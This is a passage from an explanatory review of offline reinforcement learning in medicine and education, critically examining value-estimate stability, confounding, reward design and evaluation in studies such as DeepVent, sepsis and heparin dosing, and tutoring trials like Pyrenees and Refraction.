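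2. **Trend.** Plot the average estimate throughout training and choose a stopping rule in advance. The robot-arm results support this, as do the mazes where Diffusion-QL's policies succeeded and later collapsed. A fall can mean different things under different algorithms, and no experiment gives a general rule for how long a curve must stay level.

3. **Seeds.** Train again with different random seeds and compare the recommended doses. In a pole-balancing task, Wissmann, Hein and colleagues, in *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?*, fitted networks to the same targets with 100 different seeds. The resulting policies varied widely in nearly every round. The number of seeds and the acceptable level of disagreement are judgements.

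4. **Coverage.** Count how often the policy recommends a dose that is rare for patients in that state, and report the range of values this allows. The ICU-Sepsis results show why. The count should cover states and doses together, as in the filter by Liu and colleagues. A minimum of 20 cases, as in ICU-Sepsis, is a convention.

5. **Two unlike evaluators.** Use FQE and weighted importance sampling on patients whose records the learner did not use. FQE can fail through bootstrapping and importance sampling through a lack of matching stays, so they have different weaknesses. In the sepsis experiment, simply averaging their scores or rankings worked better than the doubly robust estimate. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports four estimators side by side. But *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026)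 warns that evaluators can agree because they share assumptions. If the effective sample size is tiny, importance sampling cannot provide a useful second opinion. Requiring both methods to favour the new policy is a judgement.

6. **Comparison with the staff.** Run the same evaluators on the staff's policy and check the results against the returns in the records. An evaluator that fails this test should not be trusted with a new policy. Then compare the two policies, including the uncertainty in both estimates, and look at harms separately. In EpiCare, DQN earned higher returns than IQL but caused more adverse events. How large a gain would justify a trial is a judgement for clinicians and patients, and no evaluator can make it for them.

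## What do unstable values mean for treating patients?

Unstable value estimates can lead a policy to recommend treatments that doctors avoid, because the records hold too few examples to show that those treatments are bad. Researchers have seen this problem in work on ventilators and have tried to prevent it in studies of sepsis and blood thinners. But a policy with stable estimates can still be unsafe, for example if the records or rewards are misleading.

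### Treatments that doctors avoid

A program learning an Atari game makes many fatal moves, and the recordings of its play show the results. Doctors, by contrast, rarely give a treatment they expect to harm the patient. Hospital records therefore contain little evidence about the most dangerous options, so a network can easily overrate them.

In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a program that recommends six ventilator settings at once for patients in intensive care. Clinicians divided each setting into ranges, giving 26,880 possible combinations. Only 1,870 of them, or 7 per cent, appear in the records of 12,572 patients. Some of the missing combinations may be harmless, but others, such as small breaths with little oxygen, could damage the patient's organs.

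Yousuf and colleagues restricted the policy that chooses between ranges to combinations of settings that at least one patient had received. This is a sensible precaution, but settings that suited someone with failing lungs remain available for someone who is almost ready to breathe unaided.

### DeepVent

The clearest medical example of impossible values comes from DeepVent, a program for choosing ventilator settings. Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues trained it on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012 (*Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). They divided the first 72 hours of ventilation into four-hour steps, so a full episode has 18 decisions, as in the ward example.

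The state consists of 36 variables, such as age, heart rate and the acidity of the blood. Each action sets the tidal volume (the amount of air in each breath), the pressure left in the lungs after breathing out, and the share of oxygen in the air. Each setting has seven levels, which gives 343 possible actions. The final reward is 1 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −1 if not. Smaller rewards at each earlier step depend on the change in APACHE II, a score of how ill the patient is.

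Kondrup and colleagues trained one policy with double DQN and another, DeepVent, with CQL. They built the CQL program on top of the double DQN one and used the same discount and learning rate for both, so the main difference is CQL's penalty on actions that the records do not support. They used FQE to estimate each policy's value at the start of ventilation, leaving out the intermediate rewards so that no return could exceed 1.

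Double DQN's policy had an average value above 1. The average was higher still for outlier patients, who had at least one variable in the top or bottom 1 per cent when ventilation began. DeepVent's average stayed below 1 and barely changed for outliers. The two policies also recommended very different settings:

| Setting | Usual practice | Double DQN | DeepVent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidal volume, per kg of ideal body weight | 4 to 8 ml | Often above 15 ml | Mostly 5 to 7.5 ml |
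| Pressure after breathing out, in cm of water | Commonly 5 or less | Spread across the range up to 15 | Mostly 5 or less |
| Oxygen | Often 35 to 50%, or above 55% | Often in ranges that physicians rarely used | Often 35 to 50%, or above 55% |

For a patient with an ideal weight of 70 kg, 15 ml per kg is more than a litre of air per breath, compared with 280 to 560 ml in usual practice. Earlier clinical studies had linked breaths this large to lung injury and death.

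### What the DeepVent results can support

The impossible values for double DQN's policy came from FQE, which trains a separate network. They show that FQE could not value the policy properly, which is a useful warning about the policy because FQE is least reliable for actions that the records lack. Kondrup and colleagues do not report double DQN's own estimates, so this result doesn't establish whether it recommended dangerous breaths because its values were too high.

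Kondrup and colleagues hypothesize that overestimation is linked to unsafe settings. Their comparison can't settle this, because CQL also raises the values of recorded actions, which would pull the recommendations towards the physicians' settings even if double DQN hadn't overestimated anything. They tried five strengths of the CQL penalty while tuning the program. Plotting the value estimates and tidal volumes for each strength would have shown whether the two moved together.

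The test also defined outliers broadly. About a quarter of the patients counted as outliers, and one extreme laboratory result was enough, even if the other 35 variables were ordinary. A patient could also be an outlier without having received an unusual treatment.

DeepVent's advantage over physicians rests on these average values:

| Policy | Average value at the start | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
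| Physicians | 0.502 | Returns in the records |
| Clone of the physicians | 0.572 | FQE |
| DeepVent without intermediate rewards | 0.729 | FQE |
| DeepVent | 0.743 | FQE |

The physicians' number comes from what happened to their patients, while the others are predictions. The clone imitates the physicians, yet it scores 0.070 higher. FQE may overestimate values, or the clone may do better by copying the physicians' usual choices but not their occasional odd ones. Either way, the clone is the fairer comparison, and DeepVent's gain over it is 0.171, compared with 0.241 over the physicians.

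The discount raises a further question. Kondrup and colleagues trained both policies with a discount of 0.75 but do not state which one they used for evaluation. Over a full episode, a final reward of 1 at a discount of 0.75 is worth only

0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.0075

at the first decision. The physicians' average of 0.502 would then be impossible unless most stays ended within a few decisions, so the evaluation almost certainly used a higher discount. They ran FQE with d3rlpy, whose default is 0.99. If they kept the default, the ceiling for a full episode was 0.84, not 1.

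We can convert these averages into survival rates, because if a share p of patients survive, the average final reward is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Without discounting, the physicians' average of 0.502 means that 75 per cent of their patients survived, and DeepVent's 0.743 means that 87 per cent would survive under its settings. With a discount of 0.99 and full episodes, the rates are 80 and 94 per cent. Three days of different ventilator settings would have to prevent between about half and 70 per cent of deaths within 90 days. An effect that large is very hard to believe, even though DeepVent's value is below the ceiling and steady for outliers.

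The reported standard error of 0.005 does not account for this kind of uncertainty. *Deep Conservative Reinforcement Learning for Personalization of Mechanical Ventilation Treatment*, an earlier version of the paper, reported a score of 0.797 for DeepVent and the same 0.502 for physicians. That version included one more variable in the state, the breathing rate. DeepVent's scores in the two versions differ by more than ten times the standard error, so design choices seem to change the score by far more than the standard error.

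DeepVent's recommendations are still much more reassuring than double DQN's. But the comparison uses overall distributions, which can match even when individual recommendations are wrong. If one patient needs a tidal volume of 5 ml per kg and another needs 7, a policy that swaps the two volumes still produces exactly the right distribution. Yousuf and colleagues found a similar problem in one of their own policies. Its tidal volumes looked much like the clinicians' overall, but fitted the records poorly once the researchers accounted for each patient's state and other settings.

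### Sepsis and values held within limits

An earlier sepsis study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017), kept the value estimates within limits by design. It used the records of 17,898 patients to train a version of double DQN, which chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The reward was 15 for survival and −15 for death, with smaller rewards for changes in organ function and in lactate, a blood marker that rises in sepsis.

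Raghu and colleagues added a penalty for estimates above 20 or below −20 and clipped the targets to the same range. Like the clipping that Tang and Wiens used, this can hide divergence, and it can also hide differences between patients. If two next states have estimates of 25 and 60, the targets use 20 for both.

Large errors can remain within the limits. If only the final reward counted and there were no discount, a value of 10 would mean an 83 per cent chance of survival and a value of −10 would mean 17 per cent. The network could swap these two values without triggering the penalty.

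Raghu and colleagues' doubly robust estimate rated the new policy higher than the clinicians, but they warn that it may not be reliable. The policy recommends a single treatment combination for each chart, and clinicians often did not choose it, so the estimate often depends only on a model's prediction.

Raghu and colleagues relied more on a comparison of death rates. Among moderately ill patients, the death rate was lowest when the clinicians' doses matched the policy's. This was not true among the sickest patients, for whom there were few records to learn from. The researchers suggest that doctors should perhaps not rely on the policy for these patients.

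### From a range to a number

Many medical programs recommend a range of doses, so someone has to choose an exact dose from that range. Yousuf and colleagues found that value estimates can go wrong at this step.

Yousuf and colleagues trained three policies. One used CQL and chose between ranges for each setting. The other two used IQL and EDAC, and could set exact numbers for settings such as oxygen while also choosing between separate ventilation modes. EDAC trains a group of critics and lowers the value estimates where they disagree. The team estimated the return of every policy, including the clinicians', with FQE, which makes the comparison fairer than DeepVent's. They also trained a network to measure how well each policy's choices fitted the records, with higher numbers meaning a better fit.

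| Policy | Estimated return | Fit with the records |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −8.83 | Not measured |
| IQL | −6.90 | −0.38 |
| CQL | −5.42 | −28.53 |
| EDAC | −3.02 | −38.13 |

Policies with higher estimated returns fit the records less well. EDAC might really be the best policy, but FQE is also most likely to get its score wrong. Yousuf and colleagues think clinicians are more likely to accept the IQL policy, which has the smallest estimated gain.

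Sorting the IQL policy's exact settings into ranges and then turning the ranges back into numbers made the fit worse. It fell from −0.38 to −35.99 when using the most common value in each range, to −618.84 with the average, and to −2,452.91 with a random value. FQE worked only on the policy converted with the most common value. For the other two, its estimates were far too high or diverged.

A doctor would not pick a random number from a range, so the worst of these results exaggerates the danger. But DeepVent also recommends ranges, and its evaluation does not cover the exact numbers staff would enter. A policy's value estimates can therefore be stable during development and become unstable once people carry out its advice.

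### Confounding

Take 1,000 patients whose charts look the same. Half are sicker than the others in a way that doctors can see at the bedside but do not record. On a low dose of a drug, 40 per cent of the sicker patients and 10 per cent of the others would die. A high dose cuts both risks by a fifth, to 32 and 8 per cent. Doctors sensibly give the high dose mainly to the sicker patients:

| | Sicker patients | Deaths | Other patients | Deaths | Overall death rate |
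|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High dose | 400 | 128 | 100 | 8 | 27.2% |
| Low dose | 100 | 40 | 400 | 40 | 16.0% |

The high dose helps everyone, but in the records it appears to increase deaths. This is confounding, which occurs when something that affects the outcome also affects the choice of treatment. With a reward of 1 for survival and −1 for death, the value of the high dose would settle at about 0.46 and that of the low dose at 0.68. Both values are within the possible range and would be similar with every random seed. More records of the same kind would make these estimates more precise without correcting the error.

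Confounding may also affect the sepsis comparison. When clinicians gave far more treatment than the policy recommended, they may have seen signs of danger that were not in the chart. More of those patients would then die even if the policy's advice were poor. Raghu and colleagues acknowledge that factors missing from their data could be confounders.

If the doctors had recorded how sick each patient was, weighting could correct the result. This method weights each patient by one divided by their probability of getting the dose they received. Sicker patients had an 80 per cent chance of the high dose, so each of the 400 who got it counts as 1.25 patients. The others had a 20 per cent chance, so each of the 100 who got it counts as five. The weighted high-dose group contains 500 sicker patients and 500 others, with a death rate of 20 per cent. The same calculation gives 25 per cent for the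 low dose, which correctly shows that the high dose reduces deaths by a fifth.

After correct weighting, groups of patients who received different sequences of treatment should resemble each other in every recorded variable, a property called covariate balance. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, checked for it in the sepsis task that many studies use, with 25 treatments and up to 18 decisions. They trained a model to predict the clinicians' choices and compared such groups.

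On test data, weighting improved the balance for only the first two decisions. With only the five levels of fluid as treatment options, the improvement lasted for four. Two choices among 25 treatments and four choices among five both give 625 possible sequences, so part of the problem is probably that too few patients received each sequence. Eighteen choices among 25 treatments give about 10²⁵ sequences.

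Over long sequences, two standard methods for limiting extreme weights made nearly all the weights equal, so the comparison was almost the same as one without weights. The apparent balance at later steps was therefore misleading, even though the methods seemed to solve the problem.

Spear and colleagues conclude that either the sepsis studies have a high risk of bias or the available checks do not work over such long sequences. Poor balance could come from a bad model of the clinicians' choices, hidden confounding or chance. It removes a reason for trusting the learned policies but does not prove them wrong. Spear and colleagues list DeepVent among the studies that lack such a check.

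Even perfect balance between the groups would not rule out hidden confounding. Spear and colleagues present the check partly as a test for such confounding, but it cannot detect the hidden difference in the example of 1,000 patients. Their charts are identical, so the two groups match on every recorded variable, yet the high dose still looks harmful.

### Rewards that leave out the harm

*Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies* (Lim, Park and Lee, 2024) used BCQ to choose doses of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding. The data came from 1,911 hospital stays in MIMIC-III. The reward depended on a laboratory test of how long a blood sample takes to clot. It was close to 1 for results between 60 and 100 seconds and close to −1 outside that range.

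The training went well by most of the earlier checks. BCQ's estimated returns levelled off and varied less between seeds than those of three DQN variants. Its estimated return was 3.48, compared with −2.47 for the clinicians, and was far below the ceiling of about 51 for a stay of 72 hourly decisions. However, the policy gave high doses more often than the clinicians did.

The reward helps explain why this could be dangerous. Clotting times of 110 and 200 seconds both give a reward of about −1, although the longer one carries a greater risk of bleeding. Bleeding itself has no effect on the reward. Lim and colleagues describe the policy as more aggressive than the clinicians' and list the reliance on a single test as a limitation.

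The estimated gain is also shaky because it comes from weighted importance sampling over as many as 72 decisions. If the policy and the staff agreed on 95 per cent of hourly decisions, they would agree on every decision in only 2.5 per cent of the longest stays. The test set was a fifth of the data, and Lim and colleagues report no effective sample size.

The printed formula for DeepVent's intermediate reward subtracts the earlier APACHE II score from the later one. A higher score means a sicker patient, so the formula would reward the policy when patients get worse. This may be a misprint, since Kondrup and colleagues describe the reward as encouraging improvement. But value estimates can converge just as smoothly when the reward has the wrong sign, and Li and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots show that a policy can sometimes perform well even then.

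One part of a reward can also be so large that another part has little effect on the value estimates. Yousuf and colleagues compared a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death with one that counted days free of the ventilator and time with vital signs in a safe range. Under the first reward, the average value of a stay had almost no correlation with how well the patient's vital signs stayed in range (−0.04). Adding the safe-range reward to the survival reward raised the correlation only to 0.04, because the survival reward was so much larger. Under the second reward, the correlation was 0.37.

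### Time steps that blur cause and effect

Hospital staff take measurements when patients need them, but most batch learning programs work in equal time steps. Converting the records to equal steps can change what they appear to show.

The sepsis study averaged most measurements over four hours. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 50 for two hours, the doctor gives a vasopressor, and the pressure is 70 for the next two. The program learns from a state with an average pressure of 60 and the drug as the action, although the doctor was treating a pressure of 50. The state that supposedly led to the treatment already includes part of the drug's effect.

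Short steps cause a different problem. In the heparin study, staff usually tested the blood four to six hours after a dose, but the program used hourly steps, so Lim and colleagues filled the gaps partly by carrying the last measurement forward. If a dose brings the clotting time into range and staff test the blood after three hours, good rewards can begin in the third hour. If they wait six hours, the same dose gets poor rewards for three more hours. The value of the dose then depends partly on how often staff test, and they may test sicker patients more often.

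Neither distortion necessarily makes the values unstable, because the program can converge on consistent values even when it has the events in the wrong order.

### A cautious policy for diuretics

The most careful of these studies limited how often its policy could disagree with doctors. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (2025), Lee, Tang and colleagues studied loop diuretics, which help the body get rid of excess fluid. They used data from 36,570 stays at a Michigan hospital and kept the 6,805 stays from 2019 for the final test. The policy decides once a day, for up to eight days, whether to give a loop diuretic. To avoid the averaging problem, each decision uses the patient's state from the previous time window.

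Lee and colleagues sorted the patients' daily records into 60 states and kept the values in a table, which avoids runaway growth. They also applied a BCQ restriction and a penalty for uncertain actions. In 36 states, where the choice seemed to make little difference, the policy left the decision to the clinicians. It recommended what most clinicians did in 22 states and went against the majority in only two.

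| Patients in the 2019 test | Estimated deaths under clinicians | Estimated deaths under the policy | 95% interval for the reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,805 stays | 6.2% | 5.7% | −0.03 to 1.05 |
| The 2,152 stays that included either of the two disputed states | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.38 to 2.75 |

The effective sample sizes were about 3,168 and 550 stays, far larger than in Rhee's stroke study, because the policy rarely departed from normal care. When Lee and colleagues removed the rule that left decisions to clinicians, every policy's effective sample was below 10 per cent of the validation records. The values still came from a table, but the records could no longer show whether the policies were any good.

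The results also depended on how the researchers divided the patients. When they kept that rule but used only one split of the data and one set of states, the worst policy had an estimated death rate of 7.5 per cent, higher than the clinicians' 6.2 per cent.

In the two disputed states, the policy always gives the drug, while clinicians gave it about a third of the time. The patients in these states were slightly older and had mild kidney problems, which might explain the clinicians' reluctance. If clinicians withheld the drug from those who seemed too frail, the patients who received it would have done better even without it. Lee and colleagues used a wide range of recorded variables to reduce this risk but accept that some confounding may remain.

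### Testing on patients

None of these five studies tested its policy on patients. Lee and colleagues regard their results as a first step towards choosing policies for such a test. Yousuf and colleagues announced plans to start a prospective study in 2025, which would follow new patients during their treatment at hospitals in Germany, Spain and Poland. They say that any benefit would also need to be confirmed in randomised trials.

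Kondrup and colleagues suggest first using DeepVent as an adviser whose recommendations doctors can reject. They expect full automation to follow, and they write that the advisory stage would carry practically no risk. That seems too optimistic. Yousuf and colleagues warn that even a system that only gives advice can bias doctors' decisions. For example, a tired doctor might accept a tidal volume they would not have chosen alone.

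Running a program with its recommendations hidden from staff would avoid that risk. It would show how often the program suggests something unusual and whether its inputs arrive correctly, but not whether patients would do better, because doctors would still choose their treatment.

A randomised trial could answer that question, but detecting a small gain requires many patients. Suppose the diuretics policy lowered deaths from 6.22 to 5.70 per cent. A trial would need about 32,000 stays in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It would need only about 1,800 in each group if it were limited to patients like those in the disputed states and the estimated fall from 3.80 to 2.22 per cent were real. The smaller trial is far more practical, and it would test the policy on the patients whose treatment it would change most.

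## What do unreliable values mean for teaching?

An unreliable value estimate in a tutoring program is more likely to waste students' time than to injure anyone, and researchers can test a teaching policy far more easily than a treatment policy. In such tests, the results of an educational game matched the predictions, but a fractions tutor did worse than predicted.

### Tutoring as a batch problem

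Pyrenees is a web-based tutor that teaches university students ten principles of probability. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) describes how researchers learn policies from the tutor's records. Students take a pretest, work through 12 problems and take a posttest. Ten of the problems can take any of three formats: solving the problem alone, studying a worked example, or solving it with the tutor.

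The format is the action. The state is a list of 130 numbers, such as the share of correct answers so far and how many hints the student has asked for. (Other tutors choose the next topic or decide when to give a hint.) The reward comes only after the posttest, and it is the normalised learning gain:

(posttest − pretest) / (1 − pretest)

A student who goes from 0.50 to 0.75 has made half of the possible improvement, so the gain is 0.5. No gain can exceed 1, so a Q-value above 1 must be wrong. If the discount were 0.99, the highest possible Q-value at the first of the ten decisions would be 0.99⁹, or about 0.91.

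The lowest possible gain depends on the student's starting score. It is −1 for a student who starts at 0.50 and −19 for one who starts at 0.95. A student who drops from 0.95 to 0.75 has a gain of −4, which cancels out gains of 0.5 from eight other students. With only a few hundred students, a handful of strong ones having a bad day could noticeably distort the value estimates.

A single reward at the end also makes it hard to tell which of the ten decisions helped. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) uses a reward after every exercise. A wrong answer earns 0, and a right answer earns the difficulty of the exercise, measured from the easiest one. Suppose a student has an even chance of answering an exercise of difficulty 2 correctly. On the usual model of test answers, the expected reward is 0.73 at difficulty 1, 1.00 at difficulty 2 and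 0.81 at difficulty 3, so the policy sets an exercise of difficulty 2. Rewarding each exercise removes the delay, but the reward measures how well an exercise suits the student and does not directly measure learning.

The records never directly show what a student knows. Suppose that half of 100 students know a rule and answer correctly 90 per cent of the time, while the other half guess correctly 20 per cent of the time. Then 55 students answer correctly, 10 of whom don't know the rule. If their records look the same, the program gives all 55 the same next problem. Suppose a hard problem is worth 0.8 to those who know the rule and 0.2 to those who guessed, while an easy one is worth 0.6 to everybody. The hard problem has the higher average value, 0.69, so a policy with perfectly accurate Q-values would still choose the wrong problem for the 10 who guessed.

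### Small records and short courses

The two policies that Islam tested learned from the records of 2,716 and 244 students, or about 27,000 and 2,400 decisions at ten per student. Some of the Atari games had about 50 million recorded transitions. When Yue and colleagues cut their robot data to 1 per cent, value estimates diverged for every algorithm they tried. It is reasonable to worry that estimates could also diverge in tutoring, though this is an inference from robots. Tutoring records usually contain each student's complete history, which offers some protection, and errors have less chance to build up over ten decisions than over a thousand.

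In a short course, researchers can also train a separate network for each decision, starting with the last. The last network's targets are the actual test results, and each earlier network learns from the finished network for the next decision. No network supplies its own targets, so the feedback loop that drives runaway growth can't start. Errors can still pass from one network to the next, and each network has only one decision per student to learn from.

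Tutoring researchers have another advantage over hospitals, because they can let a program choose at random among sensible options. They then know the exact probability of every recorded action, and no unrecorded sign of a student's confusion can have influenced the choice. This removes the confounding that makes a good drug look harmful in hospital records. Confounding returns when students choose for themselves, since confident students may prefer to solve problems alone and might have done well in any format.

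### A prediction that held

In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014) used data from about 11,300 players of Refraction, a game in which players split laser beams to learn fractions. The program randomly chose six of seven concepts and their order, subject to a few rules that left 560 possible sequences.

The reward was 1 for each concept that a player completed after the first, up to a maximum of 5. It measures persistence as much as learning. Mandel and colleagues argue that players need some mastery to finish a concept, but accept that players can get through most levels by trial and error.

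They evaluated policies with importance sampling, which works best when there are few decisions. They weighted each reward only by the decisions that came before it. If a player's first two concepts matched the new policy's choices but the third did not, the player still counted towards the estimate for the first two. They also tested each policy on a period not used to train it, to guard against policies that worked only during, say, a school holiday.

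The researchers then tested each of four policies on 500 new players. The adaptive policy that looked best in the old records earned 32 per cent more reward, or 0.38 more concepts, than random ordering or the game designers' order. Each policy's average reward fell within its predicted 95 per cent interval.

This is good evidence that old records can identify a better teaching policy. But the intervals were fairly wide, so the test was not very demanding. The best fixed order had also looked promising beforehand, yet it did not do significantly better than a random one.

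Mandel and colleagues also warn against choosing policies by their expected cumulative reward, as some earlier tutoring studies had done. This measure is a policy's value in the same model that produced the policy, so it has much the same weakness as a learner's own Q-values. They point out that it does not necessarily approach the true value even with unlimited data.

### A prediction that failed

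The fractions tutor for fourth and fifth graders used a teaching policy to pick each pupil's next activity from a pool of 155. In its first experiment, with more than 300 pupils, none of five teaching policies led to significantly better test scores than the others, although a simulation based on a model of how pupils learn had predicted that an adaptive policy would do best. The simulation assumed that every pupil would finish 40 problems, but pupils finished about 48 under the simplest policy and averaged no more than 28 under each of the others.

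*Robust Evaluation Matrix* (Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, 2017) proposes simulating every policy in several different models of how students learn. If a policy does best in most of them, its advantage is less likely to come from a quirk of one model.

The team used this method to choose a policy for a second experiment, with 220 pupils. The new policy started with the problems that earlier pupils had finished fastest and skipped any whose skills a pupil already seemed to have mastered. The models predicted that it would raise the average posttest score by 0.31 to 2.23 points out of 16, and most predicted at least 1 point. The measured average was 7.97, against 8.12 for the simpler policy. Pupils under the new policy improved slightly more from pretest to posttest (1.55 points against 1.32), but neither difference was significant.

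One likely reason is that earlier pupils had solved the quick problems late in the course, after much practice. Pupils who met the same problems at the start took much longer. The records had no examples of these problems being given that early, so this was a form of extrapolation error, even though no value estimate diverged. All the models shared the same assumption about time, so comparing them could not reveal the error.

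### Conservative Q-learning in a classroom

Islam's classroom trial in spring 2026 involved 104 students on the probability course. In two of the three groups, students picked a format for each problem and a policy could overrule them. One policy came from conservative Q-learning (CQL), trained on data from the 2,716 students. The other came from an imitation method trained on data from the 244 students, all of whom had chosen their own formats. The imitation method gave more weight to students with high learning gains, so a student one standard deviation above average counted about 20 times as much as one equally far below. The third group got formats at random.

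| Group | Students analysed | Average posttest | Average normalised gain | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 26 | 0.908 | 0.685 | 1.52 |
| CQL policy | 27 | 0.842 | 0.485 | 1.11 |
| Random formats | 27 | 0.846 | 0.331 | 1.44 |

The analysis leaves out students with perfect pretests, who could not improve, and tops up the random group with 11 students from the year before. All three groups learned a good deal. The CQL group's average posttest score was no better than the random group's, even though its normalised gain was higher.

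The case for the imitation policy is weaker than it looks in the table. The overall difference in posttest scores between the three groups was not significant (p = 0.084, after adjusting for the pretest). The imitation policy's advantage over CQL had a p-value of 0.048 in a one-sided test, which would be about 0.10 in a two-sided test. If the true difference were as large as the measured one, a trial would need about 73 students in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Classroom trials are easier to run than hospital trials, but a single course may not have enough students for a trial of that size.

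CQL overruled students on 67 per cent of decisions, compared with 28 per cent for the imitation policy. After CQL's changes, 77 per cent of the problems were worked examples and none were collaborative. The imitation policy had students solve 82 per cent of the problems alone. These students spent 37 per cent more time on training than the CQL group, which Islam interprets as greater engagement. But solving a problem may simply take longer than reading a solution, and the extra practice could explain their higher scores.

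CQL's strong preference for worked examples does not show that its values were wrong. A policy that always takes the highest estimate will choose the same format every time, even if that format leads by only 0.01. Either a small shared error in the Q-values or a small real advantage would be enough to produce this pattern. The trial's results cover test scores, time and choices, but include no comparison of CQL's estimated values with students' actual gains. It is also unclear how many tutoring researchers plot value estimates during training. The trial therefore does not test the link between diverging values and poor policies, and the evidence for that link comes from robots, games and, more tentatively, medical records.

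Researchers could have found the preference itself without involving any students by running the policy on old records and counting its choices. A policy that never uses one of three reasonable formats deserves a closer look before anyone deploys it.

The result also differs from an earlier trial on the same tutor, where Islam reports that a CQL policy that could overrule students did significantly better than both free choice and random formats. The students may have changed since spring 2022, when the records behind the 2026 version ended, or one of the two results may be partly due to chance.

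### Choosing a policy with few students

With small data sets, luck can decide which policy looks best, just as it can when researchers pick the best of many checkpoints. Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, recommend splitting the data many times and choosing the algorithm and settings that do best across the splits. In simulated tasks from education, healthcare and robotics, this led to better policies than other ways of choosing. Repeated splitting reduces the effect of which students happen to land in which part of a split, but it can't correct for an unusual group of students, because every split draws on the same people.

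*Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (2023) used ten data splits to choose a policy for its second experiment. The options included policies trained to maximise an importance-sampling estimate, but the researchers chose one trained to imitate a policy from their first experiment. In most splits, the imitation had better estimates than the original. Neither training method needs a bootstrapped Q-value.

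Simpler methods called bandits may be enough for some teaching decisions. They use students' results to find the option that works best on average, or best for students with a certain level of prior knowledge (Schmucker, 2025). A bandit's estimates come from measured outcomes, so they cannot diverge through bootstrapping. However, bandits treat each decision separately, so they can miss that a worked example might be useful mainly because of the problem that follows it.

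Many policies are never tried on students. Azhar, Segal and Gal, for example, trained and evaluated the policy in *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning* on a public data set from an online platform with tens of thousands of users. Such a result is still a prediction, and the second fractions experiment shows that even a careful prediction can be very wrong.

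### What a poor policy costs, and whom

Learned policies have a modest record in real classrooms. Of 15 classroom studies published by 2019, three found that a learned policy was significantly better than the alternatives, and four found a benefit only for weaker students. Policies did best at scheduling independent items such as foreign vocabulary, where they beat simpler methods in 11 of 14 studies, some of them outside classrooms. They had no clear success in ordering topics that build on each other. The value of a decision depends most on what comes later when topics are linked in this way, so value estimates may also be hardest to learn there.

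Clear harm was rare in these studies, partly because designers usually let a policy choose only among activities they already consider reasonable. In the probability course, even choosing activities at random produced a solid improvement. Students there received credit for effort rather than correct answers, so a poor policy could not lower their homework grade. It could still waste an evening of study or discourage a student from continuing. If the reward is a posttest score, students who quit have no reward, and an analysis that drops them can make a discouraging policy look good. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* avoids this by judging its policy on learning gains, number of assignments and dropout together.

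A policy can also take choices away from students. CQL overruled 12 of its 39 students on all ten problems. At the first decision, just over half of each of the two groups that could choose wanted to solve the problem alone. Over the other nine decisions, that share rose to 63 per cent under the imitation policy and fell to 42 per cent under CQL. The policies seem to have changed what students wanted, which would also change the records the next policy learns from.

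An average gain can hide losses for some students. If a policy raises the scores of four students in five by 2 points and lowers the fifth student's by 5, the average still rises by 0.6. In *Get a Head Start*, Gao, Yang and Chi point out that different groups of students can do best under different policies, and that researchers often have to learn a policy entirely from old records and then deploy it directly in the next semester. Some students could then spend a whole course under a policy that doesn't suit them. A trial would need enough students in each group to detect this, and Islam's trial had fewer than 30 students per policy in the analysis.
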